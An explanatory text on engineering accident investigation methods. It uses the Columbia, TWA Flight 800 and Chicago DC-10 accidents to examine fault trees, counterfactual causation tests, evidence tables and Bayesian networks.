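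Investigators often closed an element of the fault tree on the evidence of an intact piece of wreckage, telemetry showing that a system had worked until the signal stopped, or data from an onboard recorder that survived the breakup. Two NASA groups had to agree to the closure before the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reviewed it. An element had to stay open while any of its possible causes was still open, and *Fault Tree Closure Summary* (2003), published by the Board, marks such cases "Open due to lower element". The Board had closed more than a thousand elements when it published its report, and it expected NASA to close others later.

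The wiring is one example of a closure that rested on more than a lack of complaints. Its insulation, a plastic called Kapton, can turn to carbon and conduct electricity, and a short circuit from damaged Kapton wire had disrupted an earlier *Columbia* launch. Investigators compared how 14 sensors in the left wing had failed with the failures expected from short circuits and from hot gas entering the wing. The pattern matched hot gas, and NASA confirmed this by heating bundles of wire with ovens, a blowtorch and an arc jet.

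The Columbia Accident Investigation Board was stricter than the quarry investigators about ruling out causes when the evidence was weaker. Its *Fault Tree Elements Not Closed* (2003) lists a bird strike as open and "unlikely", although no camera had recorded a bird hitting the shuttle during launch. Heavy rain before the launch also remained a possible influence, even though experiments showed that the fuel tank's foam did not tend to absorb water.

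The number of closed elements is a poor measure of how certain the conclusion was. The fuel tank has more than half of all the elements because its team listed each type of foam, each place on the tank and each step in manufacture separately. A less detailed tree would have had far fewer elements to close and could have led to the same finding. Most of the ten "likely" elements are steps in one sequence of events rather than rival explanations: the foam at the front of the tank had a faulty design or manufacture, a piece came off during launch, air carried it to the left wing, and it broke a panel or seal on the wing's leading edge. Three of the six fuel tank elements in this group concern the foam's manufacture, and at least two others concern a neighbouring heat-resistant material that the Board could not rule out but had not implicated.

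Among the "possible" causes is a hit on the leading edge by a micrometeoroid or a piece of space debris. The probability of such a hit during the mission was 1 in 13,800, and Bayes' rule is needed to turn this into the probability that a hit caused the accident. The foam strike is known to have happened because it was filmed. If the foam had only a 1 in 100 chance of breaking through the wing, it would still be 138 times as likely an explanation as a hit in orbit, even if every such hit were fatal.

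To test whether a foam strike could breach the wing, the investigators used a gas gun to fire pieces of foam at leading-edge panels from other shuttles, and the damage showed that it could. Melted metal and insulation on the wreckage also pointed to a hole in the eighth panel of the left wing. The case against the foam therefore did not depend on closing the other 1,550 elements, and any cause missing from the tree would have had to produce the same damage in the same place.

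Some of the open elements turned out to be dangerous anyway. Each booster had a large explosive bolt at the top, and a "bolt catcher" on the fuel tank had to trap half of it when the booster separated. NASA had never tested the catcher design it was flying. In the investigators' tests, every catcher failed below the expected load. One failed at 44,000 pounds, less than the roughly 46,000 that a fired bolt exerts. Radar had also tracked an unidentified object of about the right size leaving *Columbia* when the boosters separated.

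The Board concluded that the bolt catchers were unlikely to have been involved, because the impact of such a heavy object would probably have registered on the shuttle's sensors and the evidence that foam was the cause was overwhelming. It still listed a failure of the catcher's structure as "possible" among its open elements. Under either assessment, the next launch would have carried the same risk, and the Board recommended that NASA test and qualify the catchers it flew.

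## The TWA Flight 800 fuel tank explosion as a test case

On 17 July 1996, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris, exploded 12 minutes after taking off from New York, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators had no record of how the accident began comparable to the film of foam hitting *Columbia*'s wing. The NTSB's official report, *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* (2000), attributes the accident to an explosion of fuel vapour in the centre wing tank, but investigators had not established what ignited the vapour after four years of work.

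According to the FAA's *Trans World Airways Flight 800, N93119*, the tank could hold 12,890 gallons but contained only about 50, because the flight did not need more. Air-conditioning units beneath the tank had run for about two and a half hours before departure and warmed the fuel. The NTSB repeated the flight with another 747 and estimated that the vapour was at 101 to 127°F (38 to 53°C) when the tank exploded. In laboratory tests, such vapour could ignite at 96°F (36°C).

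The wreckage showed that a beam inside the fuel tank broke before anything else, and the first pieces to fall came from in and around the tank. That beam fails at a pressure difference of 20 to 25 pounds per square inch, and burning fuel vapour in the laboratory produced 39 to 52.

A bomb or missile was harder to dismiss, because the FBI had found traces of explosive on three pieces of wreckage. But investigators recovered about 95% of the fuselage, and none of it had the pits and craters that a high-energy explosion leaves. The traces would have dissolved after two days in the sea, and those pieces had probably been there longer. The NTSB thought the traces might have come from the military ships and crews that recovered the wreckage.

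A simple fault tree for the accident looks like this:

- The tank explodes if both of these happen (AND gate):
  - The tank contains flammable vapour
  - Something ignites the vapour, which could be either of these (OR gate):
    - The fuel gauge wiring, which needs both of these (AND gate):
      - Excess voltage reaches the wiring outside the tank
      - The wiring, or a part connected to it, releases the energy inside the tank
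    - Another source, such as a pump, lightning or static electricity

The tests settled the first input, so an analyst could switch it on as a house event. The ignition source remained open.

### Boeing's fault tree

The FAA had not required a fault tree when it certified this model of 747 in 1969. Boeing drew one for the investigation in November 1996 and revised it the following month. The tree had 167 basic events, and its top event was ignition in the centre wing tank. Boeing assumed that every tank contained flammable vapour, and assigned most of the other events a failure rate and an exposure time, which the usual formula converts to a probability.

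Boeing had little time, so its engineers set many of the rates by judgement. They chose a named probability class and then replaced it with a number: 10⁻⁵ for "probable", 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ for "improbable" and 10⁻¹⁰ for "extremely improbable". On the FAA's current scale, 10⁻⁵ is the lowest value in the "probable" class, and 10⁻¹⁰ is a tenth of the upper limit for "extremely improbable".

Most entries the NTSB reproduced have an exposure time of eight hours. For example, Boeing put the rate at which sealant decays and exposes bare metal at 10⁻⁷ per hour, which gives a probability of 8 × 10⁻⁷. A wiring fault that reaches the fuel gauge leads in the left wing has a rate of 2.44 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and a probability of 1.95 × 10⁻⁶. A few events have much longer exposure times. Boeing used 60,000 hours for the failure of explosion-proof equipment to work as designed, which at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour gives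 a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁴.

Boeing's diagram put the probability of the top event at 8.45 × 10⁻¹¹. Boeing also listed the failure rates and exposure times in a table, but some of these values did not match the diagram. When NTSB staff put the table's values into the tree, they got 1.46 × 10⁻⁵, about 170,000 times higher. The FAA's limit is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, so the tank met it only with the diagram's values. The exposure times suggest that both results are per flight, but dividing them by eight hours would still leave the first below the limit and the second above it.

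These are some of the mismatches:

| Basic event | Probability in the diagram | Probability in the table | Table ÷ diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap to ground exists | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 12.5 million |
| Foreign object provides a ground in the tank | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1 million |
| Enough energy to ignite the vapour | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 |
| Wire-to-wire short | 3.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.95 × 10⁻⁶ | 60 |
| Optimum air gap exists | 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 36 |
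| Circuit breaker fails closed | 0.286 | 0.248 | 0.87 |

The first two mismatches matter most, because the table lists as certain events that the diagram lists as very rare. Boeing had used two different failure rates for the short between wires. For the optimum air gap, it had used the same rate but different exposure times, 0.22 hours in the diagram (13 minutes, roughly how long Flight 800 had been in the air) and eight hours in the table. The air gap event also appeared a second time in the tree with different values. The circuit breaker mismatch is harmless, because the rate and exposure time agree and the values differ only because the diagram uses the approximation λt and the table uses the exact formula.

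Neither total fits the accident record. The accident aircraft had made 16,869 flights. For 100 aircraft with that many flights each, the diagram's figure implies a 1 in 7,000 chance of even one explosion, and the table's implies about 25 explosions. Boeing's *Submission to the National Transportation Safety Board for the TWA 800 Investigation* (2000) mentions only one other well-documented fuel vapour explosion in the centre tank of a Boeing airliner, on a 737 in Manila in 1990. The table's figure therefore looks much too high, even allowing for the fact that such tanks contain flammable vapour only about a third of the time. The diagram's figure is hard to believe because an explosion has happened.

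In June 1998 the NTSB asked Boeing to review the tree and revise it where necessary. Boeing declined, and the NTSB asked NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center for an opinion. NASA's reviewers thought many of the rates and exposure times were too low. They wrote that the calculation "cannot stand up to peer review and should not be viewed as realistic". They couldn't fully check the tree's logic without engineering drawings, but they would have expected a different structure.

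Boeing replied that the tree was a tool to guide the early investigation and had not gone through the FAA review that a certification document would. It said revising the tree would be a "paper exercise" because by 1998 the main questions were already under investigation. This is a reasonable defence of the diagram as a list of things to inspect, although Boeing acknowledged that the investigation had found events missing from it. The reply does little to justify the probabilities, however. A checklist did not need a top-event probability, and if investigators were to use the probabilities to decide where to look first, errors of a factor of a million could mislead them.

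### Eight hours or the life of the aircraft

One of Boeing's entries is a metal object in the tank that could create a spark. Its failure rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, and with an exposure time of eight hours its probability is 8 × 10⁻⁶. But a loose piece of metal does not disappear after each flight. It stays until somebody opens the tank and finds it. The NTSB pointed out that some of the faults in Boeing's tree would probably stay hidden until heavy maintenance, which could be more than 2,000 hours away, and that others might never come to light. For the metal object, the choice has this effect:

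| Exposure time | Probability that the object is present | Compared with Boeing's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.000008 (1 in 125,000) | – |
| 2,000 hours | 0.002 (1 in 500) | 250 times higher |
| 93,303 hours, the aircraft's age | 0.089 (1 in 11) | 11,000 times higher |

The 2,000-hour figure is the peak, reached just before the inspection, and is twice the average. If ignition requires two hidden faults and the analyst makes the same mistake for both, the calculated probability of having both faults is too low by a factor of 250 × 250, or 62,500.

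Boeing had assumed that the fuel gauge system worked normally on the previous flight, which may explain some of the eight-hour figures. A fault that disturbed the gauge's readings would have been noticed by then, but according to the FAA, sulphur in jet fuel can leave conductive deposits on the gauge's probes without affecting the readings. Airlines did not routinely inspect these parts, because engineers expected the gauge to stop working before it became dangerous. The appropriate exposure time for a fault that doesn't affect the readings may be the life of the aircraft.

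### Ruling out ignition sources

Engineers generally take 0.25 millijoules (mJ) as the minimum energy needed to ignite this type of fuel vapour. In tests at the California Institute of Technology, under the conditions at the aircraft's altitude, the minimum was 0.5 mJ at 122°F and 500 mJ at 104°F. Both temperatures are within the estimated range for the tank, so the energy required could have varied a thousandfold between parts of the tank.

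The NTSB compared each possible source with these energies, or with the damage it should have left:

| Possible source | Main evidence against it | NTSB's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning | No storm in the weather data or witness reports | Very unlikely |
| Meteorite | No matching hole, and an expected strike on any aircraft only once in 59,000 to 77,000 years | Very unlikely |
| Missile fragment | The warhead had to explode within 40 feet and would have marked the nearby structure | Very unlikely |
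| Small explosive charge | Test charges left pits and curled metal, but the recovered tank had none | Very unlikely |
| Heat from outside the tank | No heat damage of the kind it would have caused | Very unlikely |
| Fire spreading through the vents | The vapour there was too cool to sustain a flame | Very unlikely |
| Burst engine or air-conditioning turbine | The recovered units showed no sign of it | Very unlikely |
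| Jettison pumps | Investigators recovered both, and flame barriers of a similar design worked in tests | Very unlikely |
| Scavenge pump | The switch was off, and the flame barriers worked in tests | Very unlikely |
| Static electricity | No more than 0.03 mJ | Very unlikely |
| Radio transmitters outside the aircraft | Less than 0.1 mJ | "Did not produce enough energy" |
| Passengers' electronic devices | About a tenth of the power needed for a spark | "Played no role" |
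| Interference from the aircraft's own wiring | No more than 0.125 mJ in tests on a real aircraft | Unlikely |

The NTSB's list of findings uses "very unlikely" for both a scavenge pump malfunction and a meteorite, although the evidence against the two differs greatly in strength. The scavenge pump removes the last of the fuel from the tank, and nobody found its motor. In its analysis, the NTSB wrote that a malfunction of this pump "could not be entirely ruled out", but the list of findings does not mention the missing motor.

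The remaining candidate was a short circuit that sent excess voltage into the fuel gauge wiring, the only electrical wiring inside the tank. This wiring was designed to release no more than 0.02 mJ, so both inputs to the lower AND gate had to occur.

For the first input, the evidence was circumstantial but fairly strong. Boeing allowed the gauge wires to run in the same bundles as wires carrying up to 350 volts. Much of the insulation on the recovered wiring was cracked or damaged, and metal shavings were found within two inches of where the gauge wires had run. In laboratory tests, water or lavatory fluid dripping on damaged wires caused short circuits for up to 25 minutes without tripping a circuit breaker. About 400 mJ could pass to a neighbouring wire, enough to ignite the vapour except near the cool end of the tank's temperature range.

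The damaged insulation shows only that a short circuit was possible. The NTSB found similar damage on other old airliners, and those had not exploded. Three signs of electrical trouble on the flight itself are more informative:

- About two and a half minutes before the explosion, the captain remarked on a "crazy" fuel flow reading for one engine.
- The background electrical hum on the captain's voice recorder channel dropped out twice in the last second.
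- The recovered gauge for the centre tank showed 640 pounds of fuel, although the ground crew had recorded 300. In tests, stray power on a gauge wire could shift the reading by several hundred pounds.

The NTSB accepted that these anomalies might have had separate causes.

Investigators had much less evidence for the second input, the release of energy inside the tank. They recovered only about four feet of the tank's gauge wiring. They found conductive deposits on gauge parts from the aircraft, but no clear evidence of a spark, and they could not determine where or how ignition had occurred.

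The lack of spark marks is weaker evidence against a spark than the lack of bomb damage is against a bomb. A bomb would almost certainly have left marks on the recovered structure, but a small spark may leave none, and the later fire could have destroyed any that existed.

In its statement of probable cause, the formal finding on why an accident happened, the NTSB called a short circuit outside the tank the "most likely" ignition source of those it had evaluated. "We cannot be certain that this occurred," Bernard Loeb, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, told a public hearing, as Lopez reported for FlightGlobal. The NTSB also did not claim that its list of sources was complete. Boeing agreed that the tank had exploded but maintained that no ignition source had been found and that its own tests had not produced a plausible one.

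### Why the NTSB wanted a second line of defence

The NTSB named two contributing factors, neither of which depended on which ignition source set off the explosion. One was that the aircraft had heat sources under the tank, with nothing to keep the heat out or make the fuel vapour nonflammable. The other was the assumption that designers could prevent explosions solely by eliminating every ignition source.

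In 1999 the FAA proposed that manufacturers re-examine their fuel tanks with failure modes and effects analyses and quantitative fault trees. The NTSB concluded in finding 19 that such analyses should not be the "sole means" of showing that a tank is safe. Boeing's fault tree had shown how easily bad data can produce a reassuring number. The NTSB wondered whether trees that the FAA had accepted for certification had similar flaws, though it did not examine any in this investigation. Even careful analysts lacked a complete source of failure data, and many wiring faults were hard to see during the inspections on which the calculations relied.

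Fault trees could also miss a failure altogether. In 1997, Boeing submitted failure analyses and fault trees for the rudder of its new 737s. Two years later, an engineering review board identified catastrophic failures that were not in them.

Finding 20 went further and called a design philosophy that relies only on removing ignition sources, while accepting flammable vapour, "fundamentally flawed". The argument is easiest to see at the AND gate:

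P(explosion) = P(flammable vapour) × P(ignition, given flammable vapour)

Manufacturers and the FAA had traditionally set the probability that the tank vapour was flammable to 1. Boeing called this conservative, which was true for known ignition sources because it overstated their danger. But it also meant that designers did not count reducing the vapour as a safeguard and had no second protection against an ignition source they had overlooked.

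The NTSB cites an FAA estimate that heated centre tanks contained flammable vapour for about 35% of the fleet's operating time. Filling them with nitrogen on the ground, known as inerting, could reduce this to about 2%. If ignition is equally likely at any time, this reduces the risk of an explosion by a factor of about 17. An analyst can calculate that reduction without knowing the probability of ignition or identifying every possible cause. The NTSB's *TWA 800 Overview* lists for further study the need for a reliable, independent way to survive a failure "regardless of the calculated probability".

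The risk appears to be higher in warm weather. An industry working group had documented 16 fuel tank explosions, 11 of them in May, June or July. The group proposed limiting flammable conditions to 7% of operating time, about the level it had calculated for wing tanks. The NTSB objected that wing tanks had exploded too, and wanted to eliminate flammable vapour as far as technically feasible.

### The industry's position and the later rules

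Boeing told the NTSB in April 2000 that preventing ignition was a "sound" philosophy that had served the industry well. Manufacturers and airlines had inspected the fuel systems of more than 850 aircraft and reported only minor problems. Boeing accepted that less flammable vapour would improve safety further, but thought that reducing the flammability of centre tanks to near that of wing tanks was practical, at best, only in future designs. An advisory study in the late 1990s had concluded that military inerting systems were too heavy, complicated, unreliable and costly for airliners.

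Before the accident, the FAA's main fuel tank rule dealt only with temperature, requiring designers to keep every part of the tank safely below the point at which fuel ignites by itself. In 2001 the FAA issued Special Federal Aviation Regulation 88, which required manufacturers to re-examine the existing fleet for ignition sources and correct them. Manufacturers found many more, on many different models, and two more accidents involved fuel tank explosions. This is good evidence for finding 20, because engineers had believed that these designs kept ignition sources out.

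Inerting meanwhile became more practical. Military systems keep oxygen at 9% or less so that a tank can survive incendiary bullets. FAA tests showed that 12% was low enough to protect against the ignition hazards likely on an airliner, which allowed cheaper equipment. In November 2005 the FAA proposed requiring a means of reducing flammability on aircraft with high-risk tanks, and it has since issued rules intended to reduce it substantially.

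A further rule, adopted in November 2007, treated wiring as a system in its own right and required targeted maintenance for it. Airlines had previously left wiring alone until a specific problem appeared, so a hidden fault could remain for the life of the aircraft.

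## Testing causal links with other logics

The NTSB found that a short circuit most likely ignited the fuel vapour on Flight 800 in July 1996. A fault tree of the accident shows only that a short circuit could have ignited it. No single input to an OR gate is necessary in general, but in a particular accident one input may have been necessary because none of the others happened. To support a finding about what caused a particular accident, investigators have to test the link between two events that did happen.

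### The counterfactual test

Peter Ladkin's group at the University of Bielefeld in Germany developed a method for this called Why-Because Analysis. It relies on two tests, which Ladkin explains in *Root Cause Analysis* (2012):

- **Counterfactual test:** A is a necessary causal factor of B if B would not have happened without A.
- **Causal completeness test:** The list of factors behind B is complete if, had B not happened, at least one of the factors would not have happened either. In other words, with all of them in place, B was bound to follow.

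The first test comes from the philosopher David Lewis. The analyst imagines the "nearest possible world" without A, in which everything else stays as close as possible to what happened. Suppose the pressure tank burst after relay K2 stuck, and every other part was sound. In the nearest world where K2 moves freely, the pressure switch still works, so it cuts the current, the pump stops and the tank does not burst. K2 therefore passes the test. A world in which K2 sticks but a passer-by unplugs the pump is irrelevant.

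Ladkin and Loer, in *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents*, illustrate the need for completeness with an aircraft that stalls and hits the ground. The stall alone does not fully explain the crash, because an aircraft that stalls at 6,000 feet can recover. The analyst has to add that the pilots did not recover in time. Nobody expects a recovery at 100 feet, but Ladkin and Loer would still include the failure to recover, since it might prompt research into recovering from a stall at that height.

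The analyst starts with the accident, finds its immediate causal factors among the known facts, and then looks for the factors behind those. If the list of factors is incomplete, the analyst collects more facts or adds an assumption and labels it as one. The analyst stops according to a rule chosen in advance. This produces a Why-Because Graph, in which an arrow runs from each factor to what it helped cause. Graphs of airline accidents typically have 30 to 120 boxes.

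Every factor leading to a box was necessary for it, so the factors work like the inputs to an AND gate. The graph has no OR gates because it describes how one accident happened, not all the ways it could have happened. The graph can also include normal behaviour, such as a pilot following a procedure, which an analyst looking for failures could easily miss.

The tests do not determine which facts the analyst should collect. Ladkin acknowledges that beginners find it hard to pick out the relevant facts from a narrative, and that the graph is of limited help in working out how to prevent another accident. Control-based accident analysis is more structured because it starts from how people and equipment were supposed to keep the system safe.

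The counterfactual test also does not determine what would have happened, such as whether a warning from the fire inspectors would have prevented the Allentown explosion.

### The missing link in the Chicago DC-10 report

On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine, along with the pylon that held it, while taking off from Chicago. The aircraft rolled to the left and crashed, killing everyone on board. Ladkin and Loer reduce the NTSB's statement of probable cause to this chain:

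1. Improper maintenance damaged the pylon.
2. The engine and pylon separated from the wing.
3. The slats on the left wing retracted, and two warning systems failed.
4. The left wing stalled.
5. The aircraft rolled and hit the ground.

Slats are movable panels on the front of a wing that let an aircraft fly more slowly without stalling. One of the failed systems would have warned the pilots of a stall, and the other would have alerted them that the slats on the two wings were in different positions.

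The problem is between steps 3 and 4. A warning system gives pilots information but does not produce lift, so its failure cannot directly cause a stall. The slats alone do not explain the stall either, because their retraction did not make it inevitable. The NTSB's simulator tests had shown that the pilots could control the aircraft with the left slats retracted, provided they flew faster than the left wing's new stall speed of 159 knots.

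The missing fact is that the pilots flew too slowly for a wing without slats. The airline's procedure for an engine failure called for a pitch attitude that slowed the aircraft towards 153 knots, normally a safe speed, but the roll began at 159 knots. The pilots could not see the wing from the cockpit, and neither warning system was working. All this is in the body of the NTSB's report but not in its statement of probable cause.

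Ladkin and Loer add the pilots' speed as a single step between the slats and warnings on one side and the stall on the other. Their own test suggests a slightly different graph. The pilots were following the procedure and would have slowed down even if the slats had stayed out, so the retraction did not cause the low speed. It acted on the stall directly:

- The left wing stalled because of both of these:
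  - The slats had retracted, which raised the wing's stall speed to 159 knots
  - The pilots let the speed fall to 159 knots, because of all of these:
    - The airline's procedure called for slowing down
    - The stall warning had failed
    - The slat warning had failed

Either warning alone would presumably have made the pilots speed up, so the loss of each passes the counterfactual test. This conclusion is less certain than the finding about control, which rests on simulator tests. Ladkin and Loer can only "imagine" that the pilots would have reacted, although the NTSB's report indicates that they were excellent pilots. Including their speed in the graph does not blame them, because the graph also includes the procedure.

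The omission may have affected the public debate. McDonnell Douglas, which built the DC-10, largely followed the official cause statement in a special report and did not mention the missing factor. The company said that the accident had not resulted from any design deficiency and that the backup in the stall warning system exceeded industry standards. Ladkin and Loer reply that the standards must then have been too low. The NTSB had reached much the same view, since it recommended fully redundant warning systems despite the omission from its cause statement. There is no direct evidence that a fuller statement would have changed the manufacturer's argument.

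Ladkin and Loer report similar gaps in the official causes of a 1993 Airbus A320 accident in Warsaw, which left out the position of an earth bank and the state of the runway surface, both controlled by the Polish authorities.

### Did it exist, and did it matter?

A counterfactual test is of little use if the supposed cause was never there. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) therefore has its investigators test each possible factor in stages, as the ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) explains:

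- **Existence:** Was the event or condition present?
- **Influence:** Did it affect the accident, the severity of its consequences, or another factor already shown to have contributed?
- **Importance:** If the investigators can't show any influence, is the factor still worth pursuing for the sake of future safety?

A factor that passes the first two tests is a "contributing safety factor". To pass the influence test, investigators must believe that the outcome would probably not have happened without the factor, and the ATSB sets a numerical threshold for "probably". The third test lets investigators report a danger even if it played no proven part in this occurrence. For example, if a crew was tired but flew normally, the investigators may still want to know whether the airline's rosters are too long.

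The ATSB gives its investigators a list of questions for each test. Smoke in an aircraft cabin could not have affected the pilots unless it reached the cockpit. If a train driver braked less than half a second after a fault light came on, the light probably wasn't the reason for braking, unless the driver was expecting it. The ATSB also warns against circular arguments, such as inferring bad training from a lack of knowledge and then using the bad training as proof of that lack.

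Investigators record the answers in an evidence table, which lists each piece of evidence, its strengths and weaknesses, and whether it supports the proposed finding, opposes it, has no effect or leaves them unsure. The NTSB did not use this format for Flight 800, but part of a table on the suspected short circuit might look like this:

| Test | Evidence | Comment | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The fuel gauge showed 640 pounds instead of 300 | Stray power could cause this, but so might something else | Supports |
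| Existence | The hum on the captain's channel dropped out twice | It happened in the last second, which fits | Supports |
| Existence | The insulation on the wiring was damaged | Other old airliners had similar damage | Unsure |
| Influence | Wet, damaged wires passed on about 400 mJ in tests | This was enough to ignite the vapour in most of the tank | Supports |
| Influence | Nobody found clear evidence of a spark in the tank | A small spark may leave no mark, and most of the tank's gauge wiring was missing | Unsure |

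The table separates two easily confused claims, that a short circuit happened and that it ignited the vapour. The ATSB requires such a table for every key finding but does not publish the tables in its final reports, so readers must reconstruct the reasoning from the text.

The tests can keep investigators from presenting a plausible explanation as a finding when the evidence is too weak. After an airliner flew into high ground near Lockhart River in Queensland in 2005, many experts might have thought it likely that poor teamwork between the pilots had contributed. But there was no usable cockpit voice recording, and the ATSB decided it did not have enough evidence to make that finding.

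Some factors pass the counterfactual test too easily. In one ATSB example, a train leaves ten minutes late because its driver was late for work, and then hits a bus on a level crossing. If the train had left on time, it would have missed the bus, so the driver's lateness passes the test. The ATSB excludes it because being late does not make a train more dangerous.

In its other, harder example, a crew takes off in a 25-knot crosswind, above the airline's limit of 20, and hits objects that maintenance workers have left on the runway. The decision to take off increased the risk, and without it there would have been no collision. The ATSB excludes the decision because it had no "meaningful" relationship to the accident, a condition that is not in its formal definition. A more specific counterfactual gives the same result without this extra condition. If the wind had been 15 knots, the crew would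 have taken off within the limit and hit the same objects, so breaking the limit made no difference to the collision.

### Turning a fault tree into a Bayesian network

The tests so far give a yes or no for each link. A Bayesian network can also represent influences that only make an event more likely. Like a Why-Because Graph, it consists of boxes and arrows, but each box also has a table with the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the boxes that point to it.

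Bell's water heater makes a small example. With yearly tests, the relief valve has a 4.4% chance of being seized, and the controls have a 10% chance of leaving the burner on in a given year. The fault tree multiplies the two, which gives a 0.44% chance of a burst. Now suppose that one heater in five is neglected, and that neglect affects both the valve and the controls:

| Event | Well-maintained heater (80%) | Neglected heater (20%) | All heaters |
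|---|---|---|---|
| The valve has seized | 2% | 14% | 4.4% |
| The controls leave the burner on | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Both, so the tank bursts | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.92% |

The averages for the valve and the controls are the same as before, but the chance of a burst has more than doubled, to about once in 110 years. Neglect makes each failure more likely but doesn't break both parts at once, as the usual kind of common-cause failure does, and an ordinary fault tree has no gate for that. The AND gate becomes a table too, with a 100% chance of a burst if both failures occur and 0% otherwise. If somebody would notice the problem and shut off the gas one time in ten, the analyst can replace the 100% with 90%.

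The analyst can also enter evidence at any point, and the probabilities change throughout the network:

| What is known | Chance that the heater is neglected | Chance that the controls leave the burner on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 10% |
| The valve has seized | 64% | 21% |
| The valve has seized, but maintenance was good | 0% | 5% |
| The tank has burst | 91% | 100% |

A seized valve suggests that the controls may be faulty too, because the owner may have neglected the heater. Once the analyst knows how well the owner maintained it, the valve provides no further information about the controls.

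Finding a seized valve raises the estimate for the controls from 10% to 21%, but deliberately jamming the valve would leave it at 10%, because jamming it would not make the owner more careless. Updating the estimate is therefore not yet a counterfactual test. To calculate the effect of a change, the analyst has to cut the arrow from maintenance to the valve and set the valve's state directly. The result is right only if the network's arrows show what causes what.

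The fault tree needed two probabilities, whereas the network needs five, plus the table for the gate. An event with ten yes-or-no influences would need 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of influences. The figures for neglected heaters are invented, and a real analyst might have nothing better. Many sets of figures would give the same averages of 4.4% and 10% but a different chance of a burst, so an analyst could not detect wrong figures from records of how often each part fails.

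### The Dutch air transport model

A Boeing 747 freighter crashed into an apartment building in Amsterdam in 1992, and concern about the growth of the city's airport later led the Dutch parliament to demand a causal model of aviation safety. The Netherlands Ministry of Transport's *Causal Model for Air Transport Safety* (2009) describes the result, a Bayesian network with about 1,400 boxes and 5,000 arrows that covers 33 kinds of accident from departure gate to arrival gate. The developers first drew event sequences and fault trees, then converted them into one network so that influences such as crew fatigue could affect many branches.

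To avoid enormous probability tables, they described many of these influences with rank correlations, which measure how strongly high values of one quantity go with high values of another. In a small demonstration, either of two subsystems can cause an accident if it fails and its operator does not recover the situation. Training and fatigue affect both operators. This shared influence raised the upper end of the range for the failure probability only slightly, from 8.4 to 8.8 in 10,000, because the operators are on different sides of an OR gate and it matters little whether they make mistakes at the same time. In the water heater, both failures had to happen together, so a shared influence doubled the risk.

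The network was more useful for estimating the effect of a change. Setting training at 150 hours over three years lowered the average failure probability from 5.9 to 2.8 in 10,000. That figure depends on an assumed correlation of −0.7 between training and error.

Where the developers had no data, they asked experts. The Netherlands Ministry of Transport defends this, arguing that it would be unscientific to treat an influence as absent just because nobody has measured it. That is a fair point, but guessing the size of an influence can give a wrong answer, just as leaving it out can. The ministry concedes that the experts' judgements depended crucially on which influences they were given and how the list was phrased.

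Even the recorded data covered few accidents. The model's fault tree for accidents in which pilots lose their sense of which way is up has 20 basic events, and the developers had only ten accidents from which to estimate each event's share. One was the crash of a Gulf Air A320 off Bahrain in August 2000, when the captain wrongly felt the nose rising and pushed it down at 1,000 feet. The developers assigned a cause to the failure of each safeguard. The causes included darkness, the captain's failure to use the attitude indicator, and the first officer's failure to monitor him properly.

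The model therefore depends on the causal claims in accident reports, and many reports leave out information required for the model. In an international database of about 35,000 accidents and incidents, only a few per cent of the records of controlled flight into terrain gave any information about the ground proximity warning system.

The developers used all the available data to build and calibrate the network, so they had none left to test it independently. They also warn that errors of a factor of 1.5 in successive layers quickly build up to orders of magnitude. They consider the model strongest for comparing safety measures, but an error in the estimated influence of training would distort any comparison that involves training.

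In *Qualitative and Quantitative Analysis of Marine Accidents Using a Human Factor Framework*, Chen (2010) combined Why-Because Analysis, fault trees and a Bayesian network to study the 1987 capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*.

### When either failure would have been enough

Lawyers have long known of cases in which the counterfactual test fails. The ATSB cites one in which two huntsmen independently shoot the same person at the same moment. If either bullet alone would have been fatal, the victim would have died even if one of the huntsmen had not fired, so by this test neither caused the death.

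The same can happen with the pressure tank. Suppose investigators find that relay K2 had stuck and that the pressure switch and the timer relay had also failed. If K2 had not stuck, current through the pressure switch would still have held K2's contacts closed. If the pressure switch or the timer relay had worked, K2 would still have been stuck. None of the three failures passes the test, although together they explain the rupture.

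The completeness test at least reveals the problem, because a rupture with no causal factors is unexplained. The analyst can then add a box such as "nothing cut the power to the pump", but the Why-Because Graph has no OR gate to show the two routes beneath that box.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different test, known as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition contributed to a result if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were all present and together enough to produce the result. For equipment failures, this means finding the minimal cut sets whose members all occurred. K2 alone is one such set, and the pressure switch and timer relay are another, so all three failures count as contributing. A fault tree drawn before the accident can therefore help identify contributing failures that the counterfactual test misses.

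The ATSB noted that the NESS test was more complex, did not solve every problem and had not come into wide use. If one bullet kills a victim and a second hits the body a minute later, the second still seems to belong to a set of conditions sufficient for the death. In such cases, investigators need evidence of the order of events.

When either of two failures was enough to cause an accident, engineers should fix both, so for prevention it often doesn't matter which one gets the blame. But an investigator who tests them one at a time may find that neither was necessary and drop both. Testing them together avoids this mistake, because the tank would not have burst if neither failure had occurred.

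### When every link holds but the chain does not

Suppose a pump leaks, so the operators switch to a spare, which overheats and starts a fire. Both links pass the counterfactual test, because the operators would not have switched without the leak, and if they had not switched, they would have shut down the leaking pump and there would have been no fire. But if the first pump also had a hidden fault that would have made it overheat that afternoon, there would have been a fire even without the leak.

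The leak is still in the Why-Because Graph. Ladkin calls any factor on a path to an event a "causal predecessor" of that event, and defines a root cause as a necessary causal factor with no predecessor of its own under the stopping rule. The leak could therefore be a root cause of a fire that would have happened anyway. An investigator should test a distant factor directly against the accident, as well as against the next link, before claiming that it caused the accident. The faulty maintenance at Chicago passes both tests, since a sound pylon would have kept the engine on the wing.

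Uncertainty also builds up along a chain of causes. In an example from the ATSB, a shift roster makes a ship's first mate tired, and the tired mate makes a mistake. If each link has a 67% chance of being real, and the two are independent, the chance that both are real is 45%. If the links are never both false, that chance drops to 34%. With independent links at 90% each, the chance that both are real is 81%.

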